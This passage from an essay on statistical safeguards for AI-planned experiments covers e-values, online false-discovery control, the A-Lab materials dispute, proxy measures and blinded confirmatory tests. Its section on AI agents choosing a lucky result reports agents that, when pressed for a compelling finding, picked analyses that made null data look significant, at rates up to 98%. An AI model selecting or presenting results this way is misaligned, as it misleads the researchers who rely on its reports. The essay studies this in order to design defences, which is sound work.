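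*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a variant that starts with a smaller budget but draws on it only for tests with weak results, typically those with p-values above 0.5. This saves budget when many hypotheses are true. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON had more power than LORD only when more than 5% of hypotheses were true, so it would be a doubtful choice for a campaign in which 1% are.

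Both methods need each test's p-value to be correct on its own. The standard proofs also require the p-values for false hypotheses to be independent of each other and of the rest. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the guarantee to some positively correlated tests that are close together in the sequence. For trials with a shared control group, *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* (2021) adapts LOND, an older and simpler rule, to allow planned interim looks at each treatment.

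None of this helps with the coloured impurity. It makes the individual p-values wrong, and a method for combining p-values can't correct them.

An online budget is also open to abuse. A planner could test hypotheses already known to be true, then use the budget those discoveries earn to test unlikely ones. The share of false findings on the whole list might stay near 5% even if most of the new and interesting findings were false. Someone therefore has to decide which hypotheses may earn budget.

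### Betting against the null hypothesis

LORD and SAFFRON control false findings as new hypotheses arrive. A planner also has to decide when to stop collecting data on the current hypothesis, which is the problem of looking at the data repeatedly without a schedule.

One solution is to measure evidence with e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of a bettor who wagers against the null hypothesis (the claim that there is no effect) in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a laboratory compares a new coating with the old one in pairs of scratch tests, and the null hypothesis is that the new coating wins at most half the time. The bettor starts with $1 and bets half of the current total on the new coating before each pair. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so the bettor can't expect to gain if the null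 hypothesis is true.

The chance that the total ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. Eight straight wins bring the total to $25.63, and the laboratory can then stop and claim a result at the 5% level. After a poor start, the laboratory can carry on. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that such measures of evidence remain valid whatever the reason for stopping or continuing.

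This flexibility requires stronger evidence. One standard formula converts a p-value $p$ into the e-value $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01, which would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level, gives an e-value of only 5. Reaching 20 in a single experiment would require a p-value of 0.000625.

### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of AI agents that uses e-values to check hypotheses written in ordinary language. One agent proposes an experiment that could refute the null hypothesis. A language model checks whether the experiment is relevant, and another agent carries it out and reports a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value, multiplies it by the earlier ones, and stops when the product is high enough or the budget runs out.

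In one example, the hypothesis was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. At the 10% level, the e-value had to reach 10:

| Test | p-value | Running e-value |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Related gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Variants that affect the gene's activity | none | none |
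| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The published totals imply that the third test, which gave no p-value, halved the e-value as the first had done.

The guarantee requires three conditions. First, if the main null hypothesis is true, the narrower one in each experiment must also be true. Second, the agents must choose each experiment without seeing its data, so the agent that designs experiments sees only descriptions of the datasets. Third, the decision to stop may depend only on data already used.

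Huang and colleagues tested POPPER at the 10% level on three collections of hypotheses, scrambling data to create cases with no effect. POPPER wrongly validated 8% to 10% of these cases and detected 58% to 64% of the real effects. Without the relevance check, the error rates rose to between 13% and 34%. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, they were 23% on one collection and 78% on another.

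So the guarantee depends heavily on an AI system's judgement of which tests are relevant. The relevance checker was somewhat more lenient than human raters. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while the human raters put the figure at 77%. The models in these experiments are now old, but *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that AI agents still make subtle errors of inference even in well-defined hypothesis tests.

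POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. At the 10% level, it could validate about 990 of the 9,900 false hypotheses in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues left the false discovery rate to future work.

### Extending the guarantee to a whole search

Guo's 2026 method addresses this gap for searches in which each accepted candidate becomes the starting point for the next. The candidates are machine-learning models, but a campaign that keeps modifying its best coating has a similar structure. In a simulation where no candidate was an improvement, repeating a valid e-value test over 500 candidates led to at least one false acceptance 99.9% of the time. Guo therefore sets each candidate's threshold based on its place in the sequence and the number of earlier acceptances. *e-GAI* (2025) had already developed e-value versions of LORD and SAFFRON, and in one of Guo's comparisons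 these versions raised power from 62% to 89%.

The method also requires the search to freeze each candidate before the data used to judge it arrive. Guo tested this requirement with candidates that had no real advantage. Frozen candidates passed 0.05% of the time. When the search used the same data to pick the best of 64 variants and to judge it, 3.8% passed. When it picked the variant in the same way but judged it on new data, 0.06% passed.

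However, strict control of every step can reject too many real improvements. In Guo's main simulation, the most powerful of the strict methods accepted 25% of the truly better candidates and made no false acceptances. A simpler rule based on average performance in the same two settings accepted 87% of them, with a false discovery rate of 3.4%, and finished with a better model. A laboratory that only wants to know where to look next may reasonably prefer the simpler rule.

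Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to separate search from testing more cleanly in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They used AI systems to look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as how often an image generator makes cats orange. With existing search methods, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. They then used half of the budget for the search and half to test the proposed patterns on fresh queries.

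The final selection used a rule that works however the tests are correlated. Announcing $k$ findings from $K$ hypotheses at a target false discovery rate $\alpha$ requires each finding to have an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha k)$. With 100 hypotheses and a 10% target, a lone finding needs an e-value of 1,000, while ten findings need only 100 each. The false discovery rate fell to around the target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the lost power with a method that adjusts to the number of hypotheses actually tested, but the search can then use only a coarse version of the evidence.

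### How often AI agents select a lucky result

All these methods assume that the analyst reports tests honestly and doesn't choose among them afterwards. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how AI agents behave when they can choose. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked four leading agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result at rates ranging from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for GPT-6-Luna (97 of 99 datasets).

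The analyses were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The agents erred by choosing an analysis that happened to look good on the data they had. Some corrected for multiple tests, but that did not solve the problem, because the data had also influenced which tests they counted.

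The agents were under pressure to produce a compelling finding, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. They also vary between models. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as immigration and found that their conclusions tended to follow those beliefs. Yet 86% of the analyses passed a review by another AI system. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect of the immigration beliefs with the model Miao and colleagues used, but found no such effect in two newer ones. One of the newer models was GPT-6-Luna, which almost always found something when asked for a compelling result.

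A reader of the final report can't easily detect this kind of selection. Gunsilius and colleagues detect it by resetting the agent and rerunning it on many random subsets of the data. If the agent tends to choose the same analysis only when it looks significant, they raise the p-value to compensate. With 640 reruns for each dataset, GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate fell from 98% to 5.1%.

The correction makes real effects harder to find. In a version of the simulation with a modest real effect and fewer reruns, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. The method also assumes that no person revises the agent's instructions after seeing results. It is most useful when new data cannot be obtained.

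Poor experiments add to the false findings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, says that studies commonly use too little data, present single runs as typical, or fail to estimate random variation.

### Rules for trials, applied to discovery

A more basic objection to importing the trial's error controls is that E20 mainly covers confirmatory trials, whereas most AI-planned campaigns are exploratory, meant to find ideas worth testing. ICH says its principles are relevant to every phase of clinical development, but it allows more adaptations in exploratory trials, and their protocols may only need to give general principles instead of an exact rule. Its reason is that "independent confirmation of findings will usually follow in one or more separate trials".

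Even an exploratory trial comes late in drug development. A chemist who screens 100,000 compounds for activity against a protein doesn't have to show a regulator that she has corrected for testing the other 99,999. Clinical trial rules have never governed that kind of laboratory discovery. Criticising a catalyst search for not controlling its Type I error rate therefore holds it to a standard that drug researchers don't have to meet in their own searches.

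A fast campaign can blur the line between searching for hypotheses and testing them. In drug development, the two stages need different people, permissions and money, and may be years apart. An AI planner can form a hypothesis, test it and report the result within hours, using the same batch of material and the same instrument throughout. The log may not show where the search ended and the test began. A company can then present the result to customers as a discovery, but call the work exploratory if a statistician objects.

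The boundary between exploratory and confirmatory work is worth marking, but there is little reason to apply confirmatory rules to the whole campaign, because most false leads in a search waste only a few experiments. They matter more when someone outside the laboratory relies on them, or when the laboratory uses them to justify something expensive or dangerous, such as making a hundred times as much of a compound.

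A finding that has not passed a separate test should be labeled as such. Li (2026) proposes in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that every scientific output state both what the evidence supports and the stronger claim it does not support. For example, a self-driving laboratory might report that it made a material meeting stated criteria, but that it has not shown the material to be new or ready for use.

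### A separate confirmatory stage

Genetics offers a precedent for a large search followed by a strict test. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands or millions of positions. Many earlier studies of individual genes had failed to replicate. The field settled on a p-value threshold of 0.00000005, roughly 5% divided by a million independent tests, and came to expect replication in a separate group of people.

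The threshold limits false findings due to chance, and replication catches some other errors. If patients and healthy volunteers differ in ancestry, genetic variants that are common in one ancestry can appear to cause the disease. A second study that recruits people in the same way may repeat the mistake.

Geneticists can set a single threshold because the genome limits how many independent variants there are to test. An open hypothesis space has no such limit. And strictness throughout the search is expensive even when the number is known. For the campaign with 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, the alternatives compare as follows, assuming independent errors and one-sided tests:

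| Approach | True effects found | False findings expected | Work, in ordinary experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search at the 5% level | 80 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Search, then two ordinary repeats | 51 | 1.2 | 10,664 |
| Threshold of 0.000005 throughout | 3 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| The same threshold, with experiments 4.5 times as large | 80 | 0.05 | 45,000 |
| Search, then one test four times as large at the 0.1% level | 78 | 0.5 | 12,300 |

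The last approach keeps nearly all the true findings from the search and adds less than a quarter to the work, with the extra effort going to the 575 candidates that warrant it.

New data also give a better estimate of a candidate's quality, free of the bias from picking the leader. ICH warns that this bias arises even if the choice relies on a different measure that predicts the main endpoint. The bias grows with the size of the search. The top scorer among 200 equally good alloys will look about 2.7 standard errors better than it is, and the top scorer among 10,000 about 3.9. The search would also overestimate real effects, by about 14% on average for the 80 true findings in the example. The laboratory can avoid this bias by estimating each effect from the confirmatory data alone and reporting the estimate whether or not the candidate passes.

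This separate stage is the part of the trial's error control that transfers best to AI-planned campaigns. The planner can explore without a correction for every cycle. Once it freezes a candidate, the laboratory runs the fresh-batch test described earlier, using a different instrument if a shared fault is plausible. The laboratory also keeps a public count of the candidates the planner has submitted, because without one the planner could keep submitting candidates until one passed by luck.

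If the campaign has no planned end, LORD or one of its e-value versions can set the threshold for each new submission. These methods are easier to use here than in the search itself because there are far fewer hypotheses, each has a fixed form, and a person has time to screen out obvious ones that would only add to the error budget.

Some laboratories will not be able to run a fresh test, because the material is scarce or a single experiment takes months. They are in much the same position as the sponsor of the blood pressure trial, who needed the first-stage patients as evidence. They can still use the search data as evidence, but they need a correction that accounts for how the planner searched. If they can't justify one, they should present the result as a lead.

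## Endpoints, proxy measures and explanations missing from the list

A fresh test protects a laboratory from being misled by a lucky result, but it still has to measure the right property. If a coating resists scratches but peels off in the rain, repeating the scratch test on new batches won't reveal the problem.

Clinical trials guard against this through the choice of endpoint. In the FDA draft, ICH says a drug development programme should select "clinically meaningful and sensitive endpoints", meaning outcomes that matter to patients and that change if the treatment works. The sponsor names the endpoint in its written plan. In many trials, the people who judge the outcome also don't know which treatment each patient received. A doctor who hopes a drug works may read a borderline scan generously, but if she doesn't know who took the drug, she will be just as generous to the placebo group.

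The blood pressure trial uses a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Few people can feel their blood pressure, but they want to avoid strokes and heart attacks. Regulators accept blood pressure as a surrogate because, in many large trials, drugs that lowered it also reduced strokes.

AI-planned campaigns depend on proxy measures much more heavily than clinical trials do. The planner needs a result in every cycle, so it usually scores experiments by a quick instrument reading, such as the colour of a solution or the way a powder scatters X-rays. Waiting five years per cycle to see how a coating weathers would be impractical. Often the same system also interprets the reading, so it assesses results with access to the exact criteria for success.

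### How a search selects for errors

Suppose a planner is trying to increase the yield of a dye, and the instrument measures how dark the solution is. A side product absorbs three times as much light as the dye does. In this invented example, the planner controls only the temperature:

| Temperature | Dye | Side product | Reading (dye + 3 × side product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 50% | 2% | 56 |
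| 80 °C | 60% | 5% | 75 |
| 100 °C | 45% | 25% | 120 |

Between 60 and 80 degrees, the reading and the yield rise together, so a chemist who checked the measure at that stage would conclude that it worked. When the planner raises the temperature again, the reading jumps but the yield falls, and the campaign ends with less dye than it started with. Repeating the experiment wouldn't expose the error, just as it didn't expose the coloured impurity in the earlier example.

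The same thing happens when a planner picks the best of many candidates. Write a candidate's reading as $R = V + B$, where $V$ is its true quality and $B$ is the error that the instrument makes on that candidate, both measured from their averages. If $V$ and $B$ are independent and follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the average error of a candidate with reading $r$ is

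$$\mathbb{E}(B \mid R=r) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_B^2}\; r$$

The higher a candidate's reading, the larger the error it is likely to contain. If quality and error vary equally, half of the top candidate's apparent advantage is error. The highest reading among 200 candidates will be about 3.9 standard deviations of quality above average, but that candidate's true quality will be about 1.9 above. Among 10,000 candidates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The larger search still finds a better candidate, but the reading overstates its quality by more.

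Real errors can be rare but very large. Suppose the instrument is accurate for 999 candidates in 1,000 and wildly overrates the other one. A test of ten candidates has about a 1% chance of including an overrated one, while a search of 10,000 will include about ten, and they will fill the top of the ranking. A planner that learns from its results may do even worse, since it will try more recipes similar to the overrated ones.

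This problem hardly affects a trial of two doses, because nobody picked those doses from thousands by their blood pressure readings. A campaign needs regular checks of its proxy against the outcome that matters, done on the candidates that currently score highest. In the example with one bad case in 1,000, checking 50 candidates at random would miss the fault 95% of the time.

### The heart-rhythm drugs

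A reasonable proxy can fail, and in medicine such failures have harmed patients. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These worried doctors because, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering of the heart that is quickly fatal. Some drugs suppressed these beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives.

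The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended, but the rhythm disturbances that occurred were more often fatal. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths.

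A smaller trial of another heart-rhythm drug, lorcainide, failed in a different way. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 48 patients took the drug and 47 took placebo for six weeks. At the end, 8% of the lorcainide patients whom the investigators could still examine had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 38% on placebo. But nine lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators called lorcainide effective for heart rhythm and said they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

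By then only half of the lorcainide group could still be measured, and patients who had died had no heart rhythm to record. A self-driving laboratory can make the same mistake if its worst coatings crack before the scratch test and leave no reading. The laboratory should decide beforehand how to count missing results, and it is often sensible to count them as failures.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the CAST result too broadly, to heart conditions that the trial had not included. Evidence about whether a proxy predicts an outcome applies only to the kind of patient in whom researchers measured both. AI planners keep moving beyond the cases already studied, and a scratch test that predicted weathering for six polymers may not predict it for a seventh.

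### What went wrong at the A-Lab

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. In November 2023 its team announced that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted, in 17 days of continuous work. Two more needed human help, bringing the total to 43.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory worked. The researchers supplied a list of target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then scanned each product with X-rays for eight minutes, and software estimated which compounds it contained. If the target made up less than half of the product, the planner tried another recipe. The laboratory tested 353 recipes.

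Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (March 2024) that none of the 43 materials was new. Their main objection concerned how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Two metals can take fixed positions in a repeating pattern (ordered) or be scattered at random over the same positions (disordered). Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. The two forms can produce almost the same X-ray pattern, so a match to the ordered version doesn't show that the laboratory made it.

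The ordered structure predicted for one magnesium–nickel oxide should produce an X-ray peak near 21 degrees. The A-Lab's data showed no such peak and fit well with a disordered mixture that chemists had studied for years. Five other products belonged to the Naples yellow family, named for a lead-antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in the evidence for 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and often more than one:

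| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which lowered their quality, and they did not present their own fits as definitive.

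In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57 targets. After re-analyzing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked this work. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

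The two accounts disagree less than they appear to, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success and no longer presents the products as new to science. The teams still seem to differ over how well the X-ray data support the claims for some individual compounds.

The planning mostly worked. The A-Lab's learning algorithm improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all. But the planning had a weakness that came from its list of targets, because the database behind the list represents every compound as ordered. The measurements were real but limited. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that a scan can hardly show whether their atoms are ordered, and established practice in the field is to confirm a material's chemical composition as well.

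The failure was mainly in interpretation. The software compared each pattern with known structures and with the intended target, but it could not reliably assess the fit, and the team did not rule out known disordered compounds before announcing new ones. Leeman and colleagues describe this as looking only for confirmation. Chemistry World reported that one of the A-Lab's authors acknowledged that humans would have done this part better.

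The software was also an unblinded assessor, because it was given the compound the laboratory wanted to find. A laboratory could test for this bias by adding decoys to the software's list and counting how often the software reports them. The decoys would be compounds that can't form from the ingredients in the furnace.

Errors of this kind can persist after they are corrected. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a 2026 review, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, treat the episode as a warning but then cite the same 2023 work as a model of human validation. The underlying mistake has also recurred. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reports that MatterGen, a Microsoft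 model for inventing materials, predicted compounds that were already in its training data, and that such tools often misclassify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones.

### Growing confident in a wrong explanation

Nobody had properly considered the most likely explanation for many of the A-Lab's results. Bayes' rule does not prevent this kind of omission, because it only shifts probability among the explanations on the list.

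In the earlier example, the failing catalyst had a 90% chance of lasting on purified feed if an impurity was to blame and a 10% chance if heat was. The planner again starts by assigning the two explanations equal probability, but in this version both are wrong. A worn seal lets in moist air, and the catalyst lasts 60% of the time on purified feed.

In 20 runs, it lasts 12 times and fails eight times. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the impurity theory by nine, and each failure divides them by nine:

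$$\frac{p(\text{impurity}\mid D)}{p(\text{heat}\mid D)} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{12}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^{8} = 9^4 = 6{,}561$$

The planner now assigns a probability of 99.98% to the impurity theory. Yet that theory predicted about 18 successes, and it would produce 12 or fewer only about once in 2,400 attempts. Its probability is high because the heat theory fits even worse. Further runs will tend to raise it, and since so little uncertainty remains, the expected information gain from testing the question again is close to zero. The planner therefore moves on while the seal is still leaking.

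One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". If a catch-all theory under which every number of successes from 0 to 20 is equally likely starts with 1%, and the two original theories split the rest, the same 20 runs raise the catch-all to about 73%. That is a useful warning, but it provides no information about seals. The catch-all is easy to define here only because the experiment has 21 possible results. For a whole X-ray pattern, someone would have to decide what patterns unknown materials tend to produce, and the strength of the warning would depend on that decision.

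A planner that can invent theories might think of the seal by itself. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes an attempt to measure this ability. ARIA put AI systems into five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and let them experiment for up to 24 hours. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three. Some rules were not found by any model.

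These are each model's best results from three attempts, and stronger models have since appeared. The scoring is a bigger limitation for governing a campaign, because ARIA did not penalise wrong rules. The scores therefore don't show how often a model confidently submitted a false one.

### A planner that can withdraw a claim

Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, propose a check for explanations missing from the list. Their software, CARTOGRAPH, works with a library of mathematical models that might explain the data, and it makes three kinds of decision:

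- **Select:** it chooses the experiment that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty on points where the models disagree.
- **Resolve:** it declares the question settled once the experiments have pinned down all of those points.
- **Refuse:** it declines to name any model as correct if even the best one fits the data badly.

Resolving a question shows only that the data can separate the models in the library, as they did in the catalyst example. The refuse step asks whether the winner is any good. It uses a residual, the mismatch left over after each model has been fitted as well as possible:

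$$\rho = \frac{\min_\ell \lVert y - f_\ell(\hat\theta_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert \phi(y)\rVert}$$

Here $y$ is the data, $f_\ell(\hat\theta_\ell)$ is model $\ell$'s best fit, and $\phi(y)$ is a short list of features of the data, such as the peak concentration of a drug. CARTOGRAPH names a model only if $\rho$ is below a threshold and the runner-up is sufficiently worse. It recalculates $\rho$ after every experiment, so it can withdraw an earlier claim.

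Shah and Kartik tested this on simulated drug concentrations. The library held three standard models of what happens to a swallowed drug. In one the body acts as a single well-mixed container, in another absorption is delayed, and in the last the drug also moves in and out of a second container. They then generated data from three mechanisms that the library could not represent:

| True mechanism | Final residual | Outcome at a threshold of 0.25 |
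|---|---|---|
| The body's rate of clearing the drug changes over time | 0.340 | Named a model, then revoked it |
| Clearance reaches a maximum at high concentrations | 0.260 | Named a model, then revoked it |
| The gut reabsorbs drug that the liver has excreted | 0.325 | Named a model, then revoked it |
| Control: a slightly altered version of a library model | 0.134 | Named a model and kept it |

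In all three failures, CARTOGRAPH named a model at the start or after the first round, then withdrew it as more data came in. A more familiar safeguard, which measures how uncertain the best model's predictions are, flagged none of the four cases. As with the catalyst, the best available model was wrong, but its predictions had low uncertainty.

The margins are narrow, however. The mechanism with a maximum clearance rate exceeded the threshold by only 0.01. At a threshold of 0.30, CARTOGRAPH would have accepted a wrong model for it, and at 0.35 it would have accepted wrong models for all three. Shah and Kartik derived their range of 0.20 to 0.25 from the residuals of models inside the library, which is reasonable, but someone still has to choose how strict to be. Four simulated cases can't show how well that choice would work on other problems.

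A small library may fail far more often on real data. Shah and Kartik also examined 96 datasets from the US Environmental Protection Agency on chemicals taken by mouth. They skipped the 88 in which at least one of the three models could not be fitted, and they describe such failures as the situation the refuse step is meant to expose.

### Auditing the A-Lab's claims

Shah and Kartik then applied a version of the residual test to the A-Lab's 40 claims. It combined three measures: the mismatch with the X-ray pattern, the share of the product that was not the target, and the share made up of the largest other compound. They set the threshold so that 95% of the confirmed full successes fell below it. The test flagged all four claims found inconclusive in the 2026 correction and passed 32 of the 36 confirmed ones.

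If the test had flagged eight claims at random, it would have caught all four inconclusive ones only about once in 1,300 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But four cases are too few to establish a detection rate, and catching all four is statistically compatible with a long-run rate of only 40%. The threshold of 0.776 is also uncertain, since resampling the small set of confirmed claims gave a range from 0.496 to 1.088. Those same claims helped set the threshold, which partly explains their high pass rate.

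A more important limitation is that the audit measured mismatch from the refinement done by hand after the dispute, so it does not show that the A-Lab could have caught the errors while it was running. A simpler test, based only on the target's share of the product, did equally well, flagging the same numbers of confirmed and inconclusive claims. The X-ray mismatch alone flagged none of the four inconclusive claims.

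As that last result suggests, a residual test can detect a missing explanation only if the listed explanations fit the data badly. When a known disordered compound and a new ordered one produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, both fit well and the residual stays small. Shah and Kartik's definition of "inconclusive" excludes such cases, although these were the most common fault Leeman and colleagues found. Detecting them requires a different measurement, or a chemist who knows what other compounds might be in the furnace.

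Shah and Kartik claim only that the audit turns a laboratory's published results into a record of passes and flags under a fixed rule. Even so, a campaign could use the refuse step today as an inexpensive alarm, with a threshold fixed before the data arrive. An alarm would send the claim to a person, but the absence of an alarm would not count as confirmation.

### Testing the planner in simulation

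Simulation could at best estimate how often a planner will accept a wrong explanation under the conditions simulated. For adaptive trials, ICH suggests that estimating the Type I error rate may take 100,000 or more simulated trials for each set of assumptions. The FDA draft states that "even in the simplest trial designs" nobody can simulate every possible set of nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities that affect the results but are not what the trial is studying, such as how much blood pressure naturally varies between patients. ICH therefore asks sponsors to cover the plausible range and justify the gaps between the values they try.

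In a trial, the unknowns are mostly numbers within familiar ranges. Three unknowns with ten values each make 1,000 scenarios. At 100,000 simulated trials per scenario, that is 100 million trials, which a computer can manage, and a finer grid gives a better answer. In an open hypothesis space, the unknowns include the explanations themselves. To simulate a campaign, someone must program how the world responds to each experiment the planner might choose, including experiments on materials and theories it has not yet proposed. If nobody has thought of the leaking seal, both the simulator and the planner's list will omit it, and a finer grid will not add it. A laboratory can deliberately remove known explanations from the planner's library, as Shah and Kartik did, and measure how often the planner declines to name a winner, but the resulting error rate applies only to the kinds of omission tested.

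## Independent monitoring and hidden interim results

Clinical trials often hide treatment assignments from the people who judge outcomes. The A-Lab lacks this precaution. Adaptive trials also hide interim results from almost everyone involved and have a data monitoring committee review them.

### Who sees the results of a trial

The blood pressure trial keeps treatment assignments and running results from patients, the sponsor and the investigators (the doctors who run the trial), as ICH advises in the FDA draft. Running results are not safe to share even if the arms are labelled only A and B. ICH strongly recommends hiding each arm's results even in an open-label trial, where patients or doctors know who is taking what.

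Only the committee and the independent statisticians who report to it should see the data. Nobody belongs to both groups, and the statisticians do no other work on the trial. The committee itself needs at least one statistician with experience of interim monitoring.

If the committee recommends stopping early, it may also give the sponsor the main results, because the sponsor has to decide whether to stop. The sponsor needs a compelling reason for any further access, and it should keep a detailed record of who saw what.

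Even a bare recommendation can reveal the results. Suppose the rule for the blood pressure trial sets the number of patients per arm at 2,100 divided by the square of the interim effect. This is the standard formula for 90% power if patients' responses have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the sponsor announces a new target of 233 patients per arm, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the drug has lowered blood pressure by about three points more than placebo. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each one corresponds to a wide range of effects. The sponsor can also put the details of the rule in a confidential appendix, or tell hospitals only that recruitment is not finished.

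### What the secrecy is for

One purpose of hiding interim results is to stop people from changing how they conduct the trial. ICH gives the example of doctors and patients who hear that the early effect is small and mistake this for proof that the drug doesn't work. Fewer patients then enrol, and some participants stop taking their tablets or drop out. ICH describes such effects as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for".

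An AI-planned campaign to test coatings avoids much of this problem because it has no participants who might drop out after learning of poor results. The people who prepare and test the samples can still cause it. A technician who expects a coating to do well may assume that a poor reading was a mistake and repeat the test. If a useless coating has a 2.5% chance of passing, one retest after a failure raises the chance to 4.9%, and two raise it to 7.3%. A planner that chooses which measurements to repeat can raise the chance in the same way. The laboratory can prevent this with little effort by labeling the samples with codes and setting the rule for repeats in advance.

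Hiding interim results also keeps interested parties from steering the outcome. A sponsor who could see that the trial was failing might change the endpoint or keep recruiting until the numbers improved. This safeguard can't apply to the planner during a search, because the planner needs the results so far to choose the next experiment.

Trials offer a partial precedent for giving software access to interim results. For response-adaptive randomisation, ICH asks for a system that changes patients' odds of being assigned to each treatment without the sponsor's involvement. A company could similarly give its planner the search results and hide them from its own staff, but in most searches this would be a mistake. Chemists need to see the results to notice problems such as a leaking seal, and a separate confirmatory test already protects the final claim from lucky results in the search.

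The committee's remaining job is to protect participants. It needs the unblinded data to compare harms and benefits between arms. Most campaigns have no participants, and their main dangers, such as fires and toxic gas, show up on temperature sensors and gas detectors. Everyone in the laboratory should be able to read those, so safety monitoring gives no reason to hide interim results. If a planner chose doses for human volunteers, the trial's committee model would apply almost unchanged.

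### Hiding the final test

Only the confirmatory data in a campaign are worth hiding. Once the planner has chosen a coating, someone outside the team can take fresh panels of the new coating and the current product, give each panel a random code and keep the key. A second person tests the panels without knowing which is which. When the readings are final, the outsider matches them to the key and applies the threshold the laboratory wrote down before the search.

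| Information | Planner | Laboratory team | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Throughout | Throughout | On request |
| Key to the coded samples | After the verdict | After the verdict | Throughout |
| Confirmatory readings, matched to the key | Only if the monitor releases them | Only if the monitor releases them | Before the verdict |
| Pass or fail | After the verdict | After the verdict | Before the others |

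The last two rows matter if the coating fails and the planner resumes its search. Detailed readings would help it improve the coating but also help it adapt to the peculiarities of the test. If the final test reuses stored data instead of fresh batches, the planner can also adapt to chance variation in those data.

### The reusable holdout

Suppose a planner builds models to predict which coatings will crack, and the laboratory reserves 1,000 old test results, called a holdout, to score them. Suppose also that cracking is random, so no model can be right more than half the time on new coatings. The planner submits 1,000 models that guess at random and receives a score for each. It reverses the guesses of every model that scored below 50%, then takes the majority vote of all 1,000. The combined model will score about 79% on the holdout but still be right only half the time on new coatings.

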